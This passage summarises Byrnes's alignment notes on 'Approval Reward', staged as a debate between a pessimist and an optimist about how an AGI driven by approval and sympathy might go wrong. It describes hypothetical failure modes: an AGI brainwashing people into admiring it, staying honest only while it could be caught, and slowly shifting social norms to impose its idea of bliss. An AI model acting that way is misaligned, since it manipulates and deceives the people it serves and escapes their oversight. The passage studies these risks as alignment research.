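Approval Reward has its own dangers, which Byrnes presents in *Notes on technical alignment via human like social drives* as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist fears that an AGI that wanted admiration would brainwash people into adoring it. The pessimist adds that people may be honest largely because they can imagine getting caught, and a vastly more capable AGI could make plans in which getting caught was practically impossible. The optimist answers that pride doesn't need a real audience. People can care how they would look to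 Jesus or to a cartoon character, and nobody tries to brainwash a cartoon character. Byrnes concludes that such motives could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if designers set the system up correctly.

The pessimist also expects sympathy to win in the long run. An AGI that wanted both universal bliss and to respect social norms might gradually shift the norms until people accepted the bliss. The optimist thinks an AGI proud of respecting people would notice what it was doing and object. He adds that very strong sympathy would overwhelm everything else and very weak sympathy would do nothing, so some strength in between should make the AGI kind without making it a tyrant. The pessimist partly accepts this, but neither knows what that strength is.
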